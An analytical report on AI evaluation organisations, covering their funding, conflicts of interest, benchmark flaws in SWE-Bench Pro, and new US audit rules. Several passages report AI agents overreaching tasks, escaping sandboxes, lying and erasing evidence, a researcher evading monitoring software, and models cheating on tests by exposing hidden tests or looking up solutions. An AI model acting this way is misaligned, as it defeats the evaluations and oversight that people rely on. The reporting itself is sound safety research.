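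In February 2025, SEAL made an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to run joint tests. Scale AI said these might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and compared them to college readiness tests. The subjects were milder than some in SEAL's own research, which had included a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Scale presented itself in the agreement as an independent tester, but four months later a developer of frontier models bought nearly half of the company.

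In March 2026 Scale expanded SEAL into Scale Labs, adding training methods, the use of AI in businesses and work with governments to its subjects. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) says, without giving figures, that Scale operates "the industry's largest human evaluation infrastructure". By the end of October, the Scale Labs blog listed 27 posts for 2026. Some concern safety, such as the announcement of DistressBench, a set of 718 conversations that clinicians wrote to test how models respond to people who may harm themselves. Others are about drug discovery, video captions and a data set for training robots. Safety is now one of the unit's many subjects, and most of the others could help Scale sell data or software.

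### Meta's stake and its effects

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in shares without voting rights. This implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company, roughly double its valuation of the year before. Part of the money went to existing shareholders, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, so they could get cash without a full exit. Meta also got priority access to Scale's data operations and hired Wang.

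Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models. O'Brien reported that he would stay on Scale's board and that a small group of employees would go with him. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, took over as interim chief executive. Two of those who left are known by name:

- Yue, by then Scale's vice president of research, joined Meta in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). IQ.wiki gives the same month. Neither is a strong source, but they agree.
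- Ruben Mayer, who had run product and operations for generative AI, also went to Meta and left after two months, as OODA Loop's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* relates from a report by TechCrunch.

The evaluation unit's first leader left for a company whose models the unit ranks. It is unclear how many of her researchers followed her. The unit kept working, and in September 2025 it published SWE-Bench Pro, which became its most widely used coding test.

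Scale lost some of its largest customers because of the deal. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, a note by a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before pulling back, and that OpenAI also began to withdraw. Google's planned spending would have equalled about 13% of the $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue that Sacra estimates Scale had at the end of 2024. These figures are one firm's estimates. Developers give their data suppliers answers from unreleased models, safety data and clues about their plans, and they wouldn't want to send these to a company that Meta half owns.

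It is therefore surprising that in February 2026, eight months after the deal, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to the whole industry. It was probably willing to do so because a public benchmark requires very little trust. OpenAI can download the tasks, run them on its own computers and send Scale nothing. Meta's stake seems to have damaged Scale more as a supplier, and perhaps as a private tester of unreleased models, than as a publisher of tests.

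### How a leaderboard works

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether an AI agent can do a programmer's job. The agent gets a real software project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It succeeds if its changes pass new tests that the original code fails and don't break any of the old ones. The reference solutions change 107 lines of code in four files on average. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) estimate that some tasks would take a professional hours or days.

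To keep models from succeeding by memory, Scale divides the tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Who can see the tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone | Public leaderboard |
| Private | 276 | 18 start-ups that let Scale use their code | Not public | Separate leaderboard |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Not public | Unpublished |

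The open-source projects use copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share it on the same terms. Scale hoped this would discourage companies from training on the code. The private set has stronger protection because the start-ups never published their code. When Scale launched the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public tasks, but only 14.9% and 17.8% of the private ones, respectively. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* treats the private scores as a more realistic measure. They could be lower because the models had been trained on some of the public code or because the start-ups' code is harder to work with, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

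Scale uses human experts to set the standard for work that a program can't check. In one part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, professional engineers wrote 124 questions about software behavior that an AI agent can answer only by running the software. The answers are graded with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer has to contain. Under the strictest rule, an answer passes only if it includes every point, and the best models passed about 30% of the time.

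Scale's ranking rule makes allowance for luck. Every score on SWE-Bench Pro has a margin of error, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better even when the margins favour the weaker one. In a 2026 version of the public leaderboard, the top three scores were:

| Model | Developer | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 59.1% | 55.5–62.7% |
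| Muse Spark | Meta | 55.0% | 51.4–58.6% |

The ranges all overlap, so the three models share first place under Scale's rule. The margins are about as large as expected for 731 tasks. For a score of 55%, the usual formula gives 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 731), or about 3.6 points. The formula accounts for chance in which tasks were included, but assumes that the tasks themselves are sound.

Meta, which owns 49% of Scale, has two of the three leading models. This isn't evidence of favouritism, and since the tasks are public, a rival could rerun them and dispute the results. But Meta's lead may partly reflect the absence of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from the leaderboard, although OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own benchmark results for these models. On the private set, a rival would also have to trust that Meta cannot see the questions.

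Test conditions matter as much as the choice of models. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when the benchmark came out and 41.8% on the later leaderboard, though nobody had improved the model in between. Scale had probably loosened its limits, since it first ran some models with a cap on cost and 50 turns (steps in which the agent acts and sees the result), and later allowed most of them 250 turns and unlimited cost. A reader who compared GPT-5's early score with a newer model's later one would mistake some of the effect of the looser limits for progress.

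### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

By Scale's account, reported in a conference summary of *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional software engineer reviewed every problem, clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the older SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended Scale's benchmark instead. Liu cited the endorsement when announcing Scale Labs two weeks later.

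OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the endorsement in July, after five months, because it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In a separate review, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

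The flaws were of four kinds. Some tests were too strict and required details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, if a task asks for a function that sorts customers by date, but the hidden test looks for one called "order_clients", a working function with any other name fails. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which works in the model's favour.

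The best reported score on the public tasks had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks were broken, solving every sound one would have earned only 70%, so the top-scoring model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but OpenAI's engineers found them to be the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, slightly less than the extra 10.3 points. The model must also have passed tasks with other flaws, by luck, by guessing well at what the tests required, or by knowing the original solution.

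There is independent reason to suspect the last of these. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a note about memorisation to its own score for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic said its checks had flagged some of the problems. The copyleft licences evidently didn't keep all of the code out of training, and they can't stop a model from looking up the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Scale saw the same behaviour in the test-writing part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, where Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went online to find the projects' published fixes. Scale changed the tasks in July to prevent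 this.

OpenAI's estimate is credible, even if the exact share is uncertain. OpenAI had been just as hard on its own benchmark, and it had little to gain from reversing its advice after five months. But it isn't neutral, because it competes with Meta and its own models are on the leaderboard. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can check the count.

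The result is particularly awkward for Scale because it sells careful checking by human experts. OpenAI had some advantages that Scale lacked at the start. It used five reviewers for each flagged task, and it could study attempts by much stronger models, including correct solutions that a test rejected, which show where the test is unfair. This makes Scale's mistakes more understandable, but it also means that a single expert's approval is a weak guarantee.

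The closest Scale came to replying was to release a second version of the benchmark on 22 September 2026, which it described as cleaner and harder to game. In its summary, Scale conceded that benchmarks built from public software projects have "real limitations" and said it would rather keep improving this one than retire it. The summary doesn't mention OpenAI or dispute its figures. This is a sensible response, although for two months Scale's customers had only OpenAI's account of what was wrong.

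### Scale and the Center for AI Safety

Scale began as an ordinary start-up selling labelled data, first to carmakers, and none of its early funding is known to have come from effective altruism. Its best-documented personal ties outside the industry are to the American government. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office under President Trump, was an executive at Scale between Trump's two terms. The company also has military contracts.

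Scale says that its evaluation unit, SEAL, "co-created" Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs and that Open Philanthropy has funded. The unit's own grade is therefore "joint work". The exam is a reasoning benchmark meant to stay hard as models improve. In early 2025 Scale described it as a top-level test for the most advanced systems, but that is advertising and little evidence of how sound the questions are.

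Scale announced SEAL in November 2023 and was calling the exam its newest reasoning benchmark more than a year later. The partnership that produced the exam may have influenced what SEAL tested afterwards, but it isn't evidence of why Scale founded the unit. The partners also had practical reasons to work together, since Scale had many experts and the nonprofit wanted difficult questions.

The center has since added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard of AI progress. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center runs every model with the same simple tools and fixed some faults in the testing software. Adding the benchmark doesn't raise the grade, since anyone may use a public benchmark. Searches found no source confirming that Hendrycks has advised Scale.

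There may be a further link through staff. SWE-Bench Pro lists a Zifan Wang as an author, and a researcher of that name, probably the same person, helped write the 2023 paper on attacking chatbots that gave Gray Swan's founders their idea. If so, one of Scale's researchers had worked with Andy Zou, but Zou's own tie to the movement is only joint work, so the link would add very little.

Yue remains ungraded because the short accounts of her career list her jobs but not whom she knew in AI safety before 2023. Her history matters more to the unit's lineage than the exam does, since she was there from the beginning and presumably chose its first researchers. She is known to have worked at large AI developers, at Google and later at Meta.

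## How nonprofit evaluators differ in money and subject

Scale's evaluation unit gets its budget from its parent company, whereas METR, the nonprofit that Beth Barnes started inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), relies on donations. In 2024 METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its tax filing. Contributions made up 99.7% of its income and investments the rest, with nothing from selling services. It ended the year with $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate.

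### METR's donors

METR has since raised much larger sums. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists METR's share as about $17 million. This exceeds METR's total income for 2024, so the money presumably arrives over several years. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

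Tax records identify only some of METR's donors. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page in a database for charities and grant-makers, lists three grants in 2024, from ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest was a little over $4.5 million and the median was $184,000, so the three totaled less than $5 million, just over a third of METR's income. The largest grant may have been ARC transferring money it had raised while METR was still one of its projects, but the page doesn't show who gave it.

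The donors METR names include long-established American foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same models. METR also names Longview Philanthropy. Giving What We Can, an effective altruism organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income, describes an earlier Longview grant to the project on its website. Barnes has also appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. METR's grade is therefore "employment or funding". Coefficient Giving isn't on METR's list, although METR says it has many other supporters.

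METR still takes no payment from developers beyond free use of their models, although it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. In her appeal, posted under the name elizabethbarnes, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* is now stricter and rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. This excludes many of the people who understand METR's work best and can afford to support it.

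### Transluce and Palisade Research

Transluce launched as a nonprofit research lab in October 2024. One founder, Jacob Steinhardt, is a Berkeley professor who used to work at OpenAI and has helped organise reading groups on AI alignment, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. The other known founder is Sarah Schwettmann, its chief scientist. In an appeal on the donation site Manifund, Transluce said that gifts allow it to put the public interest first even when commercial incentives diverge, so it probably expects some commercial income as well.

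Jeffrey Ladish started Palisade Research in 2023. He had earlier helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his own consulting company and advised projects on existential risks, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish* (2025). Palisade is a nonprofit led by a security specialist and funded by grants, which makes it close to one of the test cases for the paymaster view.

Grantable's *Palisade Research*, compiled from tax filings, lists seven grants to Palisade in 2024, totaling $1.7 million. The largest was $726,000 from Founders Pledge. Another $98,000 came from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, long the legal home of several effective altruism projects, so Palisade's grade is also "employment or funding". Some of the other funders listed, such as Vanguard Charitable, pass on other people's gifts, and the filings don't identify the original donors. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn,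 a co-founder of Skype, supported Palisade through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Palisade Research* records $10,000 outright and a matching pledge of $1.123 million, which pays out only as other donors give.

The income and spending figures for Transluce and Palisade come from Siviq and Impala's *Palisade Research*, which both compile charities' tax data.

| | METR | Transluce | Palisade Research |
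|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Income, 2024 | $13.6 million | $6.9 million | $3.2 million |
| Spending, 2024 | $8.2 million | $1.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Largest known gift | About $17 million through the Audacious Project | Not known | Up to $1.1 million from Jaan Tallinn |
| Payment from developers | None for evaluations, but free use of models | No policy found | No policy found |

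All three took in far more than they spent, but that isn't necessarily a reason for donors to worry. Transluce had been public for only three months by the end of 2024, and an organisation that depends on a few large gifts needs reserves to cover its spending between them.

### Long tasks and hidden misbehaviour

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the model takes. METR gives the model software tasks of very different lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

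p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is 10 hours and b is 1. The model would then complete a third of 20-hour tasks, two-thirds of five-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take two and a half hours. It would be unwise to give such a model ten hours of work and expect to find it done.

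The time horizon lets people compare models released years apart. It doubled about every seven months over the six years to 2025, and forecasters now rely heavily on this trend. Irregular's hacking scores have a more immediate use, which is to help a developer decide what safeguards a particular model needs before release.

METR also studies whether AI agents do things that nobody wanted and then hide them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR charted known incidents on two axes. One showed how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. The other showed what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to a user or erasing evidence.

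On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

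As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the attack almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that the same attack would be very difficult for the most advanced models, because they did their hard thinking in written text that a monitor could read.

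Gray Swan's contestants try to make a model misbehave, while METR tries to find out whether it would misbehave without anyone asking it to. The second problem is harder to turn into a product, because a model that behaves well may not yet have faced a situation in which it would misbehave.

### What customers will and won't pay for

Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety needs philanthropy because companies won't pay for enough of it. If so, grants should fund research that no customer would pay for, and some of METR's work fits this description. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, three of which involved no AI company. All three tested Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, that anyone can download and run, so METR didn't need the companies to commission the tests or agree to them. METR also ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently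 overestimated how much AI tools had sped up their work. A company that sells such tools would be unlikely to commission this study, although a company that buys them might.

There are counterexamples on both sides. Palisade Research is a nonprofit funded by donors, but it investigates AI's hacking abilities, which developers pay Irregular to study. It studies hacking because it fears that AI agents could permanently disempower humanity. It also studies whether people can keep control of advanced models, including models that resist being shut down.

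A Transluce job advertisement describes research on how chatbots affect mental health and child safety. Such research isn't limited to donor-funded groups, since Scale has published its own benchmark of conversations with people who may harm themselves. Transluce also builds free tools for looking inside models. A user commenting on Transluce's founding letter described asking a Llama model how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and the model answered zero. The tool showed that the question had activated parts of the model associated with Indian cities and currency, apparently because "Rs" can stand for rupees. When the user suppressed those parts, the model correctly answered two. A developer might well pay for a tool like this, but would probably prefer one that its competitors couldn't download.

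Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies the progress of AI, has sold research on long-term trends to an investor. It lists a 2025 project for Sequoia Capital Global Equities on trends in scaling reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), reports fast-growing demand for its evaluations.

It is hard to predict who will pay for a test from its subject. Grants seem to matter more for reaching unwelcome conclusions and publishing them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section, with access to some unpublished material, and announced in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for sharing the material, but a company hoping to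 sell Anthropic its next evaluation would have found it harder to publish that finding.

### What two reports disclose

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a June 2026 report, and Irregular later used the model for comparison in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

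METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR (2026) concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, relying partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

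This is unusually frank, and it also affects how to read Irregular's scores. Irregular's published rule for its flag-hunting tasks counts a run as a success no matter where the flag came from. A similar scoring choice changed METR's result by a factor of more than 20.

The table compares what is known about the two assessments. The entries for Irregular on access and review come from OpenAI's general terms for outside testers, which may differ from Irregular's own contract.

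| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One set of software tasks, scored in three ways | Three sets of hacking tasks, with results by difficulty |
| Access | The final model, a "railfree" version, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | An early copy, and for cybersecurity tests also one without safeguards |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | OpenAI is a client, but the fee is not known |
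| Developer's review | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post | OpenAI reviews publications beforehand |

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

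METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had looser terms. METR sent the four companies a draft one week before publication to notify them and didn't ask for their approval. But the report says that any company could have withdrawn partway through, and that all of them could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned such cuts only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so a reader can't tell how much is missing. METR discloses more about its terms than is known about Irregular's, but its terms are not clearly better.

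### A valuation and a budget

Irregular's reported valuation rose from $450 million in 2025 to a still unconfirmed $1.5 billion in 2026, about 3.3 times as much. An early investor's gain would be somewhat smaller, because the company issues new shares when it raises money. For example, a 10% stake in 2025 would have been worth $45 million. If new investors receive 10% of the enlarged company, that stake shrinks to 9%. If the $1.5 billion includes the new money, the stake would then be worth $135 million, three times its earlier value.

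For the new investors to triple their money, Irregular would eventually have to sell for $4.5 billion, or more if their stake is diluted further. At ten times annual revenue, a generous price in most industries, it would need sales of $450 million a year. Five developers paying $10 million each would supply only a ninth of that. The rest would have to come from ordinary businesses, where Dan Lahav says he expects to find it.

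METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, less than a fiftieth of those imagined sales, although its budget must have grown since.

The two organisations are much closer in the money they have raised. Investors had put about $80 million into Irregular by September 2025, and METR's donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026. The main difference is what funders expect the money to produce. If METR found after five years that its tests were no longer needed, it could close without having failed anyone, whereas Irregular's investors would lose most of their money in the same situation.

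Grant-funded evaluators can choose their subjects freely, but they compete for staff with the developers they test. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, given the salaries AI companies were offering. In 2024 METR paid its listed staff at most about $244,000 each, although some were also paid by a related organisation. Transluce has advertised research jobs at $250,000 to $500,000.

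### Apollo Research and others between the two forms

Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that provides a legal home for other projects. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it expected AI safety to become a large market and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work. It set up a separate team to develop products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm's valuation.

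Apollo Research asked for payment before it had shareholders. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the announcement, Apollo generally asks its clients for a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. METR decided to avoid conflicts of interest by taking no fees. Apollo argues, reasonably, that an evaluation industry can't mature unless evaluators are paid fairly, but charging fees means that it has customers it could lose.

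To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If the board grows to six, a second seat will be reserved, so mission directors would hold a third of the seats in either case and could be outvoted. Apollo was still working on further safeguards at the time. It said philanthropy would continue to fund its governance work and some of its research.

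Other organisations have stayed nonprofit while taking money from industry. Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving supports, lists among its paid projects model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024. METR also paid Epoch AI to help build a software engineering benchmark. FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving among the main supporters. It also lists a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, so a developer's money can reach a nonprofit without a contract between the two.

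Venture funds run by people from the AI safety community would blur the distinction further, because they might accept a lower return in exchange for safer AI. Apollo's seed round is the most likely to include such a fund. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and SAIF. Apollo says its investors understand and support its mission, but it doesn't say who runs these funds or where their money comes from. Their ties to effective altruism are therefore left ungraded here.

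None of these four funds is a known investor in Irregular, Gray Swan, Haize Labs, General Analysis or RunSybil. They could still have been early investors in Haize Labs or Gray Swan, because not all of those two firms' first backers are known.

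## Developers as customers, and the independence of testers

Commercial evaluators get much of their income from the companies whose models they test. The developer chooses the tester, pays it, decides what it may see, and often reads the report before publication. This lets the developer reward testers it likes and quietly drop those it doesn't. Irregular's staff presumably know when they write a report that if OpenAI resents it, OpenAI could, without disputing the findings, give the next model to another firm, allow less time for the tests, or give them one vague sentence in the system card.

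A tester can favour a customer without fabricating results. It decides which tasks to include, how many attempts to allow, how long to look for problems, and whether to call a risk "limited" or "meaningful". Someone who hopes for another contract may make each choice slightly in the customer's favour and sincerely believe it was right.

A small calculation with invented figures shows when leniency pays. Suppose a tester expects future work worth V = $10 million from a developer, and a harsh report would lower the chance of getting it by d = 20 percentage points. Harshness then costs $2 million on average. Suppose also that a softened report has a q = 5% chance of coming to light, which would cost the tester L = $30 million in other business. Softening costs only $1.5 million on average. A tester that cared about nothing but money would be honest only if

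q × L > d × V

Dependence on one large customer raises V. Confidential contracts and unpublished results lower q, because nobody outside can compare the report with the evidence.

Payment by developers probably does the most harm in tests of safeguards and internal controls. A finding that a safeguard fails, or that a company has broken its own safety rules, is simply bad news for the developer. By contrast, when Irregular finds that a model is excellent at hacking, the result also shows that the model is very capable, which a developer may not mind publishing. Internal controls are what outsiders are meant to check under the new laws on AI audits.

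### Bond ratings and company accounts

The best evidence on how payment affects evaluators' judgments comes from bond ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In 1974 Standard & Poor's began charging the companies too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before the change, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had the most to gain from generous ratings.

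Nobody has been able to make a comparison quite like this for AI testers, with the same agency working under two kinds of contract and a second agency as a baseline. Standard & Poor's also had a valuable reputation in 1974, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep its ratings where they had been.

The parallel with credit ratings has limits. A company needs a good rating to borrow cheaply, whereas a developer can release a model whatever its testers conclude, so it has less reason to press them for a good result. But defaults eventually expose bad ratings, while a flattering report on an AI model may never be exposed, because the danger it missed may not materialise for years or may never be traced to the model.

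Financial auditing shows how lawmakers usually handle this problem. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and before Enron collapsed in 2001, Arthur Andersen was selling it a great deal of consulting as well as auditing its accounts. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors of American listed companies from selling them many other services, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but tried to remove the other conflicts of interest, and legislators in Illinois and California have now done much the same for AI.

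### Directors, shared investors and developers' funds

Zico Kolter is a founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan, and a director of OpenAI, which was Gray Swan's first customer. As a director, he has to act in OpenAI's interest, but as a founder he gains when OpenAI buys more from Gray Swan. This conflict of interest could lead Gray Swan to judge OpenAI too leniently, or lead OpenAI to keep an expensive supplier because one of its directors founded it.

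A board member with a conflict of interest would ordinarily leave the discussion and the vote. It is unclear whether Kolter does this when OpenAI's board discusses Gray Swan's contracts or results. The conflict matters more if he serves on a committee that decides whether models are safe enough to release, because that committee would be weighing his own company's evidence. However, OpenAI has a good reason to want him on its board. Few people know as much about how safety training fails, and without such a person the board would be worse at judging any tester's report.

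Others in similar positions have separated their financial interests from their work more clearly. Dan Hendrycks gave up his shares in Gray Swan when critics objected to them, and Apollo Research does not let employees help evaluate a developer in which they have a financial interest. But Alexandr Wang's position is at least as awkward as Kolter's, because he was to remain on Scale AI's board while running the Meta division that builds the company's most advanced models.

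Investors can also hold stakes in both AI developers and the firms that test software for them. Khosla Ventures, which led the funding round for the security firm RunSybil, was an early backer of OpenAI. Anthropic joined the round through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Menlo Ventures, and Goldman lists Jeff Dean of Google and people from OpenAI among the individual investors. RunSybil mainly tests ordinary software, so these holdings don't compromise any known test of a frontier model, but they show that developers and the people around them are willing to finance security firms they may later need.

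The relevant investors in Irregular, which tests frontier models, are Sequoia Capital, which led its funding in 2025, and Thrive Capital, reportedly a leader of its unfinished new round. From January 2027, Illinois's new AI law will require each privately held developer it covers to give a state agency a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the previous five years. A 4% stake wouldn't be listed, even though it would be worth $40 billion in a company valued at $1 trillion.

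Shared ownership is a concern because developers are so much larger than testers. If a fund held $10 billion of a developer's shares and $20 million of a tester's, a harsh report that lowered the developer's value by only 0.1% would cost the fund $10 million, equal to half its stake in the tester. The fund would want the tester to do well, but not if that meant losing so much on the developer.

There is no sign that any investor has interfered with a test, and a minority shareholder doesn't write the reports. An investor with billions in a developer might be especially keen to learn of a dangerous flaw before the model's release. Investors would more likely influence a tester through decisions about growth. A board that wants the tester to become a large security company may think its chief executive has better things to do than quarrel with OpenAI.

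### Reputation, competition and access

Irregular has a commercial reason to be honest, because a tester has little to sell if nobody believes its reports, and its reported valuation depends on ordinary businesses trusting it in the future. But those businesses will seldom see the confidential reports. Developers are best placed to judge Irregular's honesty today, and they may value tact as well as accuracy.

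Having several customers helps more. If five developers each supply a fifth of a firm's income, losing one would hurt the firm, but it could survive. The customers are also rivals. When Gray Swan runs the same attacks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a generous score for one makes the others look worse. Gray Swan could still please all three by choosing easy attacks, but its ranking would then be of little use. Irregular also works for governments, Omer Nevo told Globes. A government has no obvious reason to pay for a flattering test of somebody else's product.

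Competition among testers weakens their independence, because a developer with several firms to choose from can hire the most lenient one. Banks chose credit rating agencies this way.

The best argument for testers having developers as customers is that it gives them access to models. Sequoia Capital describes Irregular's staff as embedded with developers, testing models and building defences before release, and calls their access "unprecedented". An outsider with a public account would start later and test a model that refuses many of the relevant requests, so even an independent tester might miss the most important dangers. But the developer can withdraw this access, so a commercial tester risks losing what makes it useful.

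METR also depends on developers, though it doesn't charge them fees. Its salaries don't depend on any developer's goodwill, but much of its most valuable work does, and donors presumably give in part because developers grant it access. Still, Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company even after METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report. This is only one case, but it shows that criticism doesn't always end the relationship.

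Donors can have mixed interests too. METR refuses money from employees of frontier developers, but the rule doesn't cover outside shareholders. Someone with the money and interest to fund an AI nonprofit may well have invested in a developer. Such a donor might dislike a damaging report for the same reason as the imaginary fund. The pressure would be weaker, since a nonprofit with many donors can manage without one, and a grant already paid can't depend on next year's report.

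### What the new rules ask of an auditor

Several American rules from 2026 deal with outside auditors or evaluators. They differ in whether they are binding and how they define independence.

| Rule | Who must act | Timing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly audits from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee can't depend on the result |
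| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling audits of controls that state law requires for AI | Registration compulsory from 2029 | No interest likely to impair judgment; no auditing of one's own work |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; auditors may apply for a state designation | State criteria due by January 2028 | No operational or management dependence; the fee can't depend on the result |
| White House accord | Nobody; six companies made a pledge | Auditors due by the end of 2026 | The auditor or evaluator must be external and independent |

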